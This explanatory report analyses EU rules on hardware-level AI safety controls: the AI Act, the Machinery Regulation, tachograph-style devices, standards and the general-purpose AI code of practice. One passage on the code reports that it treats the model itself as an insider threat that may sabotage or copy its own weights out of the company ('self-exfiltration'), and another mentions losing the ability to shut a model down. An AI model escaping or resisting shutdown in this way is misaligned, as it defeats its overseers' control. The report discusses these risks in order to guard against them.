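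The new rules may cover few products at first. The UK government analysed the change because the Machinery Regulation applies in Northern Ireland. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) concludes that relatively few machines currently meet the Annex I conditions for being high-risk. The condition on third-party assessment is met even if the manufacturer can avoid the assessment by following harmonised standards. A vision system that halts a robot arm when a person approaches would probably meet the conditions. Osborne Clarke note that the two laws define AI differently, so manufacturers have to check their products against both definitions.

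The move does not affect the pumping-station controller. Although pumps are machinery, the controller is high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act because it is used in critical infrastructure, so Articles 8 to 15 still apply to it directly.

Supporters of the change want to avoid duplication. EUROGIP expects that manufacturers will no longer need separate assessments of the AI component under the AI Act and the whole machine under the Machinery Regulation. The UK memorandum also predicts a single set of tests and documents. But the AI Act already had ways to reduce duplication. Recital 37 of the Omnibus lists three, including a provision that lets companies combine the Act's risk management with their existing procedures. The change probably still saves some work, but less than comparing the two laws' requirements would suggest.

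*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) sets out the position of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which sees a gap in protection. The paper argues that the Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to those of the AI Act, and that standards cannot create a protection that legislation does not guarantee. Its hypothetical example is a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague, with no record from which the driver or a safety representative could learn why.

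The criticism overstates the gap for record-keeping, because section 1.2.1 of the Machinery Regulation already requires self-evolving machines to allow their safety decisions to be recorded. However, the records exist only to prove conformity when a national authority asks, so a forklift driver, for example, might never see them. The criticism is stronger for data governance and bias, because the Regulation has no comparable rules on either.

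The Omnibus has not removed any protection that workers currently have, because the AI Act's requirements for Annex I products will not apply until August 2028. If machinery had stayed in Section A, those requirements would have applied to it automatically from that date. They now depend on a delegated act from the Commission, which may come late or set weaker rules. Until it applies, only the Machinery Regulation's existing rules will protect workers.

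The deployer's oversight duty in Article 26 of the AI Act may never return, because it is not on the list of provisions that the delegated act must reflect. Employers will still have duties under general workplace safety law, but not this one. ETUC has also opposed an industry request to postpone outside assessment for machines that use AI as a safety function. Outside assessment matters for hardware because the assessor can test whether the stop still works when the AI has failed.

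### Whether the delegated act could name hardware

Annex III would be a natural place for a device requirement because it already contains several. The Commission could, for example, require every AI-driven mobile robot to have a stop circuit that its AI model cannot influence, and justify this as a specific version of the "stop" button in Article 14 of the AI Act. It could also require a log stored where a failing controller cannot erase it, to reflect the Act's logging duty.

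A manufacturer could object that the Commission's task is to *reflect* the AI Act's requirements, most of which let the provider choose how to comply. A compulsory second sensor, for instance, would go further than Article 15, which makes redundancy optional. The Commission could reply that the Omnibus calls for a level of protection "consistent" with the AI Act, which need not mean identical wording, and that the reason for moving general duties into a sectoral law is to adapt them to a particular kind of product.

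The Commission has the better argument when a device addresses a specific physical hazard, subject to the general limits on delegated acts. It could not use this power to require compute metering or location verification, because delegated acts under it may add only health and safety requirements for high-risk AI in machinery.

The Commission may not want to go even that far. The emergency-stop rule already applies to AI-driven machines, and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade expects that the delegated act may leave out AI Act requirements where the Machinery Regulation already deals with the risk. The most likely result is general duties, with technical standards describing the devices.

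### How the smart tachograph works

The tachograph is a closer precedent for controls in AI chips. EU law limits how long truck and coach drivers may drive without rest, and drivers and hauliers can gain by breaking the limits. The tachograph records whether they do. Like a tamper-resistant compute meter, it is a device that owners have to buy and that can provide evidence against them.

A digital tachograph records speed, distance, the driver's identity and activities, and any faults or suspected interference. A sensor on the gearbox sends protected signals to a recording unit in the cab, where the driver inserts a personal smartcard. "Smart" versions use satellite positioning to record where the vehicle is at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of driving. According to *Smart Tachograph 2*, guidance from the British hauliers' association RHA, the latest version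 also records border crossings, loading and unloading. The device stores positions only at these points, not continuously.

Each tachograph and card holds cryptographic keys. A European root authority certifies national authorities, which certify the keys in individual devices. The recording unit signs the data it exports, so an inspector can detect later changes. Public authorities therefore control the top of the chain of trust, whereas NVIDIA controls its own attestation system.

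Physical seals protect the tachograph installation because encryption cannot stop someone from unscrewing the sensor. Under *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), an approved workshop must check and calibrate the tachograph before replacing a seal.

A manufacturer needs type approval, a member state's certification of the design, before it can sell a tachograph. EU rules require a file with drawings, test results and certificates. The certificates cover whether the device functions correctly, resists attack and works with other manufacturers' cards and equipment.

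After installation, an approved workshop must inspect the tachograph at least every two years. The workshop checks that the device suits the vehicle, works properly and carries the approval mark, that the seals are intact, and that no manipulation devices are present. Member states approve and supervise the workshops. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) restricts the special cards used to calibrate tachographs to approved workshops and fitters.

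Police and transport inspectors check vehicles between workshop visits. The latest smart tachographs let them read selected data from a passing truck over short-range radio. Interparts' *Retrofitting Smart Tachographs Version 2* describes this as a way to choose which vehicles to stop, so compliant drivers can keep going.

### Fraud, cost and the compulsory retrofit

Good figures on tachograph fraud are scarce, partly because successful fraud goes unrecorded, but the device's history suggests that cheating has been persistent. One well-known trick is to put a magnet on the motion sensor, so that the tachograph records a rest while the truck is moving. Smart tachographs can compare the sensor's signal with satellite data and record a conflict. The European Commission's *TRACE II Tachograph Enforcement Guidance* (2023) lists three versions of the first digital generation and two of the smart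 generation, introduced between 2006 and 2023. Not every change was about fraud, but the latest version was promoted partly for its improved resistance to tampering. Legislators who require tamper-resistant hardware should therefore expect to revise the specification every few years.

The EU also made owners replace tachographs that still worked. New heavy vehicles have needed the latest version since August 2023. Older vehicles on international journeys had to switch by the end of 2024 if they had an analogue or early digital device, and by 18 August 2025 if they had the first smart version. According to CameraMatics' *Smart tachograph 2 installation deadline*, the duty has also covered vans over 2.5 tonnes that work across borders since July 2026. Vehicles that never leave their own country are exempt from the retrofit.

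IOTA's *Smart tachograph version 2 international retrofit warning sounded* quotes a transport consultancy's estimate that the first deadline would affect 10,000 British vehicles at about £1,000 each, or £10 million in total. The truck maker Scania allows up to five hours of workshop time for each retrofit and warns that missing a deadline could lead to fines of up to €30,000. Replacing the device therefore costs far less than the maximum fine.

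Supply was a bigger problem than price. During the changeover, *Smart Tachograph 2*, guidance from Ireland's Road Safety Authority (RSA), noted that only two manufacturers had obtained type approval for the new version. In Fleet.ie's *EU road transport ready for smart tacho deadline (G2V2)*, the hauliers' organisation IRU blames initial delays on device availability, workshop problems and technical glitches, and thanks the authorities for grace periods. But it reports that the large majority of operators were ready for the final heavy-vehicle deadline. The two-year changeover matched the normal inspection cycle, so many owners could replace the device during a workshop visit they already had to make.

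### Which of the tachograph's conditions AI hardware lacks

The tachograph mandate works because it requires one specific device, with one well-defined function, in vehicles that authorities can find and inspect. AI accelerators meet only some of these conditions.

| Condition | Tachograph | AI accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| A specified device | Detailed technical rules and type approval | No EU specification for a compliance device |
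| A measurable function | Compares driving and rest times with legal limits | Counts operations, but most AI Act duties concern risk, which a chip cannot measure |
| A useful record from each unit | One truck's record can prove an offence | One chip's count means little without those of thousands of others |
| Few manufacturers | Two had approval for the latest version during the changeover | A few companies design most advanced chips |
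| Public control of the keys | European and national authorities certify them | Chip makers control them |
| An inspection network | Approved workshops and roadside checks | No equivalent for chips in data centres |
| Presence in the Union | A foreign truck brings its tachograph across the border | A model can enter the EU market while its chips stay abroad |

Funding and legislation could create several of the missing conditions. Data centres are far fewer than trucks and do not move, so they might be easier to inspect. A retrofit at £1,000 per unit would also cost little compared with a leading accelerator, though nobody has built a tamper-resistant compute meter that could be fitted at that price.

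Location is harder to deal with. When a British haulier delivers goods in France, French police can inspect the truck's tachograph at the roadside. But a Californian developer can sell access to its model in France while keeping all its chips abroad. The EU could make verified training records a condition of selling the model, but it would depend on foreign chip makers to build the meters and on foreign governments to let inspectors in.

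A record of computation would also have a less clear purpose. Tachograph records are used to enforce a numerical limit on driving time, whereas the AI Act sets no limit on computation. Crossing the 10^25 threshold only triggers the presumption of systemic risk. Even an accurate meter could show only that the extra duties might apply, not whether the developer had assessed the risks properly.

The tachograph model suits AI-driven machines much better. A warehouse robot is physically in the Union, where inspectors can visit it, and its record alone can show whether someone disabled a safety function. Sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 of the Machinery Regulation already require much of that record. The EU could create something like a tachograph system by also requiring a sealed, standard recorder and scheduled inspections.

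## Standards, common specifications and delegated acts

The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop in its own text. The AI Act leaves that level of detail to technical standards and, less often, to common specifications and delegated acts from the Commission. The legal force of a hardware requirement depends on which of these instruments contains it. A hypothetical clause makes them easier to compare: "The stop function shall not depend on the processor running the model."

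The clause rules out the pumping station's original design, in which the stop command passes through the AI controller. A relay with its own signal line would comply, and so would a second computer that can command the drive. The clause therefore requires separate hardware but does not specify the device. It would also need to define "processor", because most modern chips contain several cores and a manufacturer could argue that a stop program on one core does not depend on a model running on another.

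### How a standard acquires legal effect

Since 1985, EU product laws have set out essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards. Article 40 of the AI Act follows the same procedure:

1. The Commission sends the European standards bodies a request that sets out what the standards must cover. It issued one for AI in 2023 and an amended version in 2025.
2. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the drafts.
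3. National standards bodies and other interested parties comment in a public enquiry. A formal vote normally follows.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request.
5. If the standard passes, the Commission "cites" it by publishing its reference in the Official Journal. Systems that follow the standard then get the presumption of conformity.

In February 2026, the European Commission explained its role to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. The Commission may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows EU law and matches the Act, so it could not insert the stop clause into a draft itself. It could ask for an independent stop in its request, or refuse to cite a standard whose stop requirement was too weak. It has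 already rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, for the Act's quality-management duty because the standard and the Act use different concepts of risk.

Under the checklist for the Commission's review, requirements should concern the product's design, not the company's competence or resources, and tests should be reproducible. A clause of this kind fits both criteria. It concerns the product's design, and an engineer can test it by freezing the model's processor, pressing stop and checking whether the pumps respond. But the wording should also leave no room for arbitrary choices, and a clause that left "processor" undefined would fail that criterion.

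The experts on the committee might not want the clause. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission replied with a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts, but that share does not measure their influence over the text. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the standards' substance, but urged more transparency.

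### What a company loses by leaving the clause out

If a cited standard contained the stop clause and the pump company ignored it, the company could still sell its controller. Article 40 gives the presumption of conformity to systems that follow a standard "or parts thereof", so the company would need other evidence only for the requirement that the clause covers.

The company faces modest pressure to follow a standard for this product, because under Article 43(2) it assesses its own controller either way.

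Biometric systems such as the stadium gate face stricter rules. The gate's manufacturer can assess its own system only if it applies harmonised standards or common specifications. If it applies only part of a standard, perhaps by omitting a single clause, Article 43(1) requires it to use a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has approved. The notified body examines the company's quality management and the system's technical documentation.

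The notified body would judge the gate against the Act, not the standard, so it could approve a different design. But the manufacturer would have to pay for the assessment and wait for it, and the certificate would last at most four years before renewal. The wait could be long, since there have been delays in setting up the national assessment system, according to recital 2 of the European Union's Digital Omnibus.

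Manufacturers of some Annex I products face similar pressure. EU toy law, for example, lets a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Under the amended Article 43(3), as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, a manufacturer of a toy with high-risk AI keeps that option only if it also applies standards or common specifications covering all the Act's design requirements. A company selling a ride-on toy car with AI-controlled brakes could lose the option by not applying the stop clause.

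### Two judgments on the status of standards

The Court of Justice can interpret a cited standard, so it could decide what "processor" means in the stop clause. In James Elliott Construction (C-613/14, 2016), the Irish Supreme Court referred a builder's suit against its stone supplier, and the Court held that it could interpret the European standard for the stone because the standard was part of EU law. A private body had written the standard, but at the Commission's request and under its supervision, and the standard had legal effects once its reference was in the Official Journal.

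Being part of EU law did not make the standard compulsory. The Court accepted that manufacturers could prove compliance in other ways.

Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four standards, three on toys and one on testing for nickel, and the Commission refused, citing copyright. In Public.Resource.Org (C-588/21 P), decided in March 2024, the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure because the standards formed part of EU law. It also treated the nickel test as mandatory, because the EU's chemicals regulation required companies to use it. Legislators can thus make a voluntary standard binding by requiring its use in a law, but Article 40 of the AI Act does not do this.

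The European Commission interprets the 2024 judgment as covering only cited standards. In its view, a draft has no legal effects and is not part of EU law, so the judgment gives the public no right to see it. This matters for AI because nearly all the relevant standards are still drafts.

### Where the AI standards stand in December 2026

Only one AI standard, EN 18286, appears to have completed the whole procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard supporting the AI Act. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its design, testing and record-keeping. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October. A company could follow this standard and still sell a controller without an independent stop, because quality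 management is a separate duty from human oversight.

Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 35 more JTC 21 documents in development. The table shows those closest to a possible hardware requirement. CEN's members sell the full drafts, and the free samples end before most of the operative clauses.

| Subject | Stage | Hardware in the free sample | Main clauses missing from the sample |
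|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | In enquiry from 7 May 2026; publication planned for January 2027 | Listed among the dependencies that create security risks | Protective measures and tests |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | In enquiry from 28 May 2026; publication planned for May 2027 | Device states and processor use, as events to record | Storage and protection of logs |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Submitted for enquiry in May 2026 | No requirement | Risk control |
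| Human oversight | No public draft found | None available | The whole text |

The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is organised by type of attack, such as poisoned data or attempts to extract confidential information, with clauses on prevention, detection and response for each. The catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), describes objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational solution achieves its security objective. That suggests a standard that tests results and leaves the choice of device to the provider. ETSI, the third European standards body, has a separate AI security standard, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), but it does not appear to have been cited under the Act.

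The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), defines an event to include an expected change that does not occur, so a missing "still running" message from a frozen pump controller would count. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and its cause. Any requirement for tamper-resistant storage would probably be in the clause on log protection, which the sample omits.

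CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) has a clause ranking risk controls, but lets providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. It defines the state of the art as generally accepted good practice, which need not include experimental research. If that definition stays, the standard will be no more useful than Article 8 for demanding a guarantee processor.

The stop clause fits best in a standard on human oversight, which seems to be the furthest behind. The risk-management draft refers by number to a standard on "Logging, transparency and human oversight", but the draft with that number now covers only logging.

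None of the public text requires a hardware control, though this is only weak evidence about the full drafts. The full drafts also seem unlikely to contain a detailed requirement for a stop circuit because these standards apply across sectors, and such a requirement would make little sense for a program that ranks job applicants. A standard for one kind of product is more likely to include one. The Omnibus amended Article 40(2) so that the Commission must also request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the Annex I product laws together. A joint standard for lifts or surgical robots could describe a particular stop circuit.

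The timetable leaves little room for additions. CEN and CENELEC announced in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that AI standards could skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. Comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version, so a successful proposal for the stop clause might appear only in a second edition.

Citation also takes time, about three months for the quality-management standard. At that pace, a logging standard published at the end of May 2027 would be cited around the start of September, three months before the Annex III requirements apply. Companies designing products for that date will have to work from drafts.

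### Common specifications

If suitable standards do not arrive, the Commission can write the technical rules itself. Article 41 allows it to adopt common specifications when two conditions hold:

- The Commission has requested a standard, and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline, or produced a standard that departs from the request or does too little for fundamental rights.
- The Official Journal contains no reference to a standard covering the same requirements, and the Commission expects none within a reasonable period.

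The logging draft reached its enquiry stage 15 months after the catalogue's due date of 12 February 2025, so the delay is easy to show. But publication is planned for 2027, so the Commission would struggle to claim that it expects no logging standard within a reasonable period. It would have a better case on human oversight if that work has no comparable publication date.

In February 2026, the Commission was not planning any common specifications. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. To adopt them, the Commission must consult the Act's advisory forum and submit the text of the specifications to a committee of member states, which can block it.

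Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but a company that departs from them has more to prove than one that departs from a harmonised standard. Under Article 41(5), it must "duly justify" that its technical solutions meet the Act's requirements "to a level at least equivalent thereto". "Thereto" is ambiguous, but it is better read as referring to the common specification, so that the company must match the protection the specification provides. If it referred to the Act's own requirements, the phrase would add nothing, since a solution that meets the requirements is already at their level.

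Suppose the stop clause were in a common specification, and the pump company wanted to run its stop program on the model's processor, in a partition isolated from the model. The design breaks the clause, so the company has to show that it is at least as safe as an independent stop. Assume that an independent stop fails once in 10,000 attempts. If the partitioned design failed at that same rate, the chance of 30,000 successful tests in a row would be

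0.9999^30,000 ≈ 5%.

The company would therefore need to pass about 30,000 tests in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that its design is no worse. At one test a minute, that would take three weeks.

The testing is affordable, but it covers only the faults the engineers thought to include. If the processor overheats, the model and the stop program fail together. The company would have to show that such shared faults are rare enough. An analysis that convinces an authority could cost more than a second processor, so many companies would follow the clause. The clause would be close to binding in practice, although a company with good evidence could lawfully do something else.

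The stop clause might not last. When the Commission cites a harmonised standard covering the same requirement, Article 41(4) requires it to repeal the corresponding part of the common specification. If that standard did not cover processors, the clause would disappear.

### What the Commission can change by delegated act

A delegated act can change the AI Act itself, but only where the Act gives the Commission that power. Under Article 97, the European Parliament and the Council each have three months to object to a delegated act, and can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the power. The main powers are these:

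| Provision | What the Commission may do | Effect on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Article 7 | Add, change or remove uses in Annex III, within its eight existing areas | Can bring more systems under the design requirements |
| Article 11(3) | Update Annex IV on technical documentation | Can make providers describe a safeguard |
| Article 43(6) | Extend outside assessment to Annex III systems other than biometrics | Can expose the pump controller's stop to an independent check |
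| Article 51(3) | Change the 10^25 threshold for general-purpose models | Changes which models have extra duties, not what the duties require |
| Article 53(5) and (6) | Set methods for measuring training computation and energy use; amend Annexes XI and XII on documentation | Can standardise how developers count operations |
| Article 2(13) | Limit requirements, including Articles 9 to 15, for some Annex I products | Can remove a requirement where product law protects people equally well |

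None of these powers lets the Commission add a requirement to Articles 9 to 15. Article 2(13), which the Omnibus introduced, only lets it limit where the Act's requirements apply. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where a product law already gives equivalent protection, so that part of the AI Act need not apply. For example, it could exempt a lift manufacturer from part of Article 14, but it could not add the stop clause.

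The Commission could address hardware-level controls indirectly through Annex IV by requiring providers to state whether the stop function depends on the model's processor, if authorities need this information to assess compliance. A provider that reports such a dependence could still sell the system, though an inspector might ask questions about it.

Extending outside assessment could have a greater effect, but the Commission must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

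The Commission's power to set measurement methods comes closest to a power to require compute metering. Annex XI already requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computation they used for training, and Article 53(5) lets the Commission set methods that make this information comparable and verifiable. The Commission could plausibly require developers to calculate the figure from counters that chips already contain. A duty to install a new tamper-resistant meter would be much harder to describe as a measurement method.

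### The "essential elements" limit

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the Commission to supplement or amend only the "non-essential elements" of a law. Parliament and the Council must decide the essential elements themselves, and the law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of each power they delegate.

The Court of Justice treats a matter as essential if it requires political choices between conflicting interests, or allows serious interference with fundamental rights. In 2012 it annulled rules that let border guards stop ships at sea and detain people on board. The Council had adopted the rules as a supplement to the EU's border code, but the Court held that only the legislature could grant such powers.

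A delegated act also has to respect the essential choices in the law. In 2018, the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's energy-labelling rules for vacuum cleaners after Dyson challenged them. The parent directive required information about energy consumption "during use", but the Commission had based the labels on tests with an empty dust container. Article 14 of the AI Act lets providers choose between building an oversight measure into the system and specifying one for the deployer, so a delegated act that removed this choice for every high-risk system would be open to a similar challenge.

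A general duty to fit AI chips with meters or operating licences would almost certainly involve essential elements, because it would bring new companies under the Act and give authorities new power over private computing. The stop clause is narrower, and legislators could probably let the Commission specify how stops must work in particular products, much as they did for machinery. But they have not given the Commission that power for Article 14, so a delegated act that added the clause today would be invalid even if the clause dealt only with non-essential elements.

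### The stop clause in each instrument

| Where the clause appears | Its legal force |
|---|---|
| Draft standard | None |
| Published standard without a citation | Voluntary and without a presumption of conformity, but possible evidence of the state of the art |
| Cited harmonised standard | Voluntary, with a presumption for those who follow it. Others must prove that they meet the Act, and biometric providers lose the option of self-assessment |
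| Commission guidelines | Shows how the Commission interprets the Act, but does not bind the courts |
| Common specification | Gives the same presumption. Others must justify a solution that is at least equivalent |
| Delegated act amending Annex IV | Can oblige providers to describe how the stop works, but not to build an independent one |
| Delegated act amending Article 14 | Invalid, because the Commission has no such power |
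| Delegated act under the Machinery Regulation | Binding for high-risk AI in machinery, if it stays within the Commission's mandate |
| Amendment of the AI Act by Parliament and the Council | Binding on every provider it covers, with no alternative unless the text allows one |

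## General-purpose models: the security duty and the code of practice

The stop clause would apply to high-risk systems such as the pump controller. Articles 51 to 56 of the AI Act set separate duties for general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice supplies the detail that standards provide for high-risk systems. Hardware matters for general-purpose models mainly because the weights of a leading model can be stolen. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect the weights and the machines that hold them, but it does not require developers to use chips that measure or limit the training run on them.

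### The duty to protect the model and its machines

Article 55(1)(d) requires providers of models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the Digital Omnibus left this wording unchanged.

Recital 115 lists the threats that the protection is meant to address: accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. Under the recital, providers "could" respond by securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, through methods such as physical access controls and established technical solutions. The infrastructure therefore clearly includes servers. But "could" leaves the choice of method to the provider, and the reference to established solutions makes the recital a poor basis for requiring a device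 that nobody has yet built.

How much hardware the duty requires depends on the threat. Suppose a thief steals a server drive that holds all of a model's weights. Encryption protects the weights only if the key isn't on the same drive, so the developer needs to keep the key in a protected chip in the server or on a key server in another building.

If a developer rents its servers, an administrator at the cloud company could copy the model's weights from memory while the model is running. Encrypting the drive does not prevent this, because the server has already decrypted the weights. In this case, a trusted execution environment may be the only adequate protection, unless the developer can move the model to its own servers and trust the staff there.

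Finally, suppose an employee tries to send the weights out over the network. At 10 gigabits a second, this takes about 13 minutes. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at one megabyte a second, it takes almost 12 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The server could still send text to 10,000 users at 100 bytes a second each. Either a network device or software can enforce the cap, so the security duty supports the cap without requiring particular hardware.

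The wording of Article 55(1)(d) doesn't support requiring providers to install chips that limit training, though an advocate of compute controls might argue that a reckless training run is also a security threat. The duty is to protect the model, whereas a limit on training would protect other people from it. A developer that trains a larger model than it announced has not suffered a theft or a leak. "Circumvention of safety measures" sounds broader, but the recital links it to malicious use and attacks.

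Article 55(1)(b) is a better basis for the argument because it requires providers to mitigate systemic risks that stem from development. One such risk is that people lose the ability to shut a model down, so a provider may need a dependable way to do so. The provider can already cut the power in its own data centre, but copies running elsewhere are harder to shut down.

The same provision is unlikely to require a chip that caps training. A company that finds a training run too dangerous can stop it without such a chip. The cap would be useful mainly against a company the regulator does not trust, and the Act deals with such companies through supervision, orders and fines. The exemption for research and development before a model reaches the market is another obstacle.

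### Hardware in the code of practice

Independent experts drafted the code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) concerns only models with systemic risk. According to the chapter, following the code helps demonstrate compliance but is not conclusive evidence of it.

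Commitment 6 covers security. A company that signs the code must first set a "Security Goal" specifying the attackers its protections should withstand. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. The code does not name foreign intelligence services, so a company could argue that it does not expect them. However, the company must take account of its models' current and expected capabilities, and that argument weakens as a model becomes more valuable to a foreign state.

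The insider threats in the code of practice include the model itself. Appendix 4.4 covers sabotage by models and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems. Its remedy for self-exfiltration is a sandbox, such as a virtual machine, which is software.

The table lists the measures most relevant to hardware, from Appendix 4 as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

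| Measure | Purpose | Hardware involved |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of every device and location that stores the weights | Keep track of all copies | None, beyond the devices on the list |
| Encryption with at least 256-bit security and keys on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) | Protect weights in storage and in transit | A security chip |
| Decryption only into non-persistent memory | Avoid leaving readable weights on a drive | Ordinary memory that loses its contents without power |
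| Confidential computing "as appropriate", in attested trusted execution environments | Protect weights while the model runs | Processors and accelerators with this feature |
| Restricted access to data centres, with regular inspections | Keep out intruders and unauthorised devices | Physical barriers |
| Limits on interfaces, such as capping the rate of output | Make it harder to extract the weights | None necessarily |

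The code's mentions of the trusted platform module and the trusted execution environment are the clearest references to hardware-level controls in any instrument supporting the AI Act. Both technologies protect the developer's property. The code does not mention compute metering, location verification or operating licences. Even attestation is used for the developer's benefit, since the code does not provide for sending the reports to the AI Office.

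Companies can also replace the listed measures. Each entry in the appendix starts with an objective, such as preventing unauthorised access to the weights during use, and then gives a means of achieving it. Under Measure 6.2, a company can use a different means if it achieves the same objective, but must justify the alternative in the Model Report it sends to the AI Office. A data centre operator, for example, should find it easy to justify keeping its keys in a central hardware security module instead of a TPM in every server, but would find it hard to justify keeping them in an ordinary file beside the encrypted weights.

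The requirement for confidential computing is more flexible still because it applies only "as appropriate". A company that serves its model from rented servers would struggle to argue that cost makes the technology inappropriate, since Asad and Grunseid measured only a small slowdown on a multi-GPU server. It would have a better case for a training run across thousands of GPUs, where the technology is less mature. Such arguments will probably become harder to make as the technology matures because, according to the code's first recital, appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art.

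A company does not have to apply the security measures in Commitment 6 to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is sensible, since a thief would gain little from stealing a model weaker than a free one. But it makes the hardware measures depend partly on what other developers publish. A company could stop using confidential computing for a model without breaching the code once a competitor releases the weights of a more capable one.

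### Who has signed, and what other providers must show

A September 2026 copy of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI and Cohere. The others are Aleph Alpha, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI has also signed, but only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of these companies probably have no model with systemic risk, so the security measures concern only some of them.

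Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign the code of practice, as reported in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Meta is not on the list of signatories, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

A provider that has not signed the code of practice must still comply with Article 55(1)(d) and, until a harmonised standard is available, show the Commission that its alternative means of compliance are adequate. The Act does not prescribe a format for this. The most practical approach is to describe how the provider meets each of the code's objectives and explain any gaps.

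Suppose a company that has not signed the code runs its model in its own data centre without trusted execution environments. To show that nobody can read the weights during use, it could document that no other company shares the machines, that two administrators must approve every login, and that outside testers failed to extract the weights. The Commission might accept this as protection against ordinary criminals, but not against a foreign state that could bribe both administrators.

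For hardware, signing the code therefore makes less difference than it seems to. A signatory that leaves out confidential computing must also justify its choice, by explaining why the technology is not appropriate or by showing that something else achieves the same objective. A company that has not signed must defend its whole approach without an agreed list to start from. It also can't rely directly on the code's exemption for models weaker than a downloadable one, because Article 55 contains no such exemption, but it could still argue that such a model needs little protection for the level to be "adequate".

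Companies have had more reason to prepare this evidence since the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The Commission could have made some of these measures binding. Article 56(9) lets it adopt common rules for carrying out Articles 53 and 55 if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the code proves inadequate. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate, so the Commission cannot use this power for now. If a later review found the security measures inadequate, the Commission could argue that it could use the power again. Common rules might then require trusted execution environments for models on rented servers. They could not introduce a limit on training, because they may only implement existing duties.

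### The 10^25 presumption

The duties in Article 55 apply only to models with systemic risk, which the Act identifies partly by the amount of computation used to train them. Compute metering could therefore appear to fit the Act.

A model must first count as general-purpose. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use an indicative criterion of more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. There are exceptions in both directions. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP falls outside the definition if it only does transcription well, as does a weather forecasting model.

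Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have the "high impact capabilities" that amount to systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. A company that has planned a very large run may have to notify before the run ends. It can argue that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, using criteria in Annex XIII that include the model's capabilities and number of users.

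No article of the Act requires a developer to get permission before starting a training run or to stop at the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and the code adds no such requirement. A signatory must confirm its safety framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The AI Office normally receives the Model Report by the release date, but in some cases up to 15 business days later. The signatory does not have to wait for the Office's approval before releasing the model.

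Providers calculate their models' training compute themselves. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) observes that the Act relies on providers' control of computing resources, since they know whether a run exceeds the threshold. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes two acceptable methods, one based on hardware use and the other on the model's architecture. Either estimate must be accurate to within 30%, and the provider must record its method.

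A simple hardware-based estimate is:

training computation = number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip × training time in seconds.

Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. This is 40% of the 10^15 used earlier to show how little a single chip's meter reveals, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Ten thousand chips then perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, and the time needed to reach the threshold is

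10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

With 100,000 chips, it would take less than three days.

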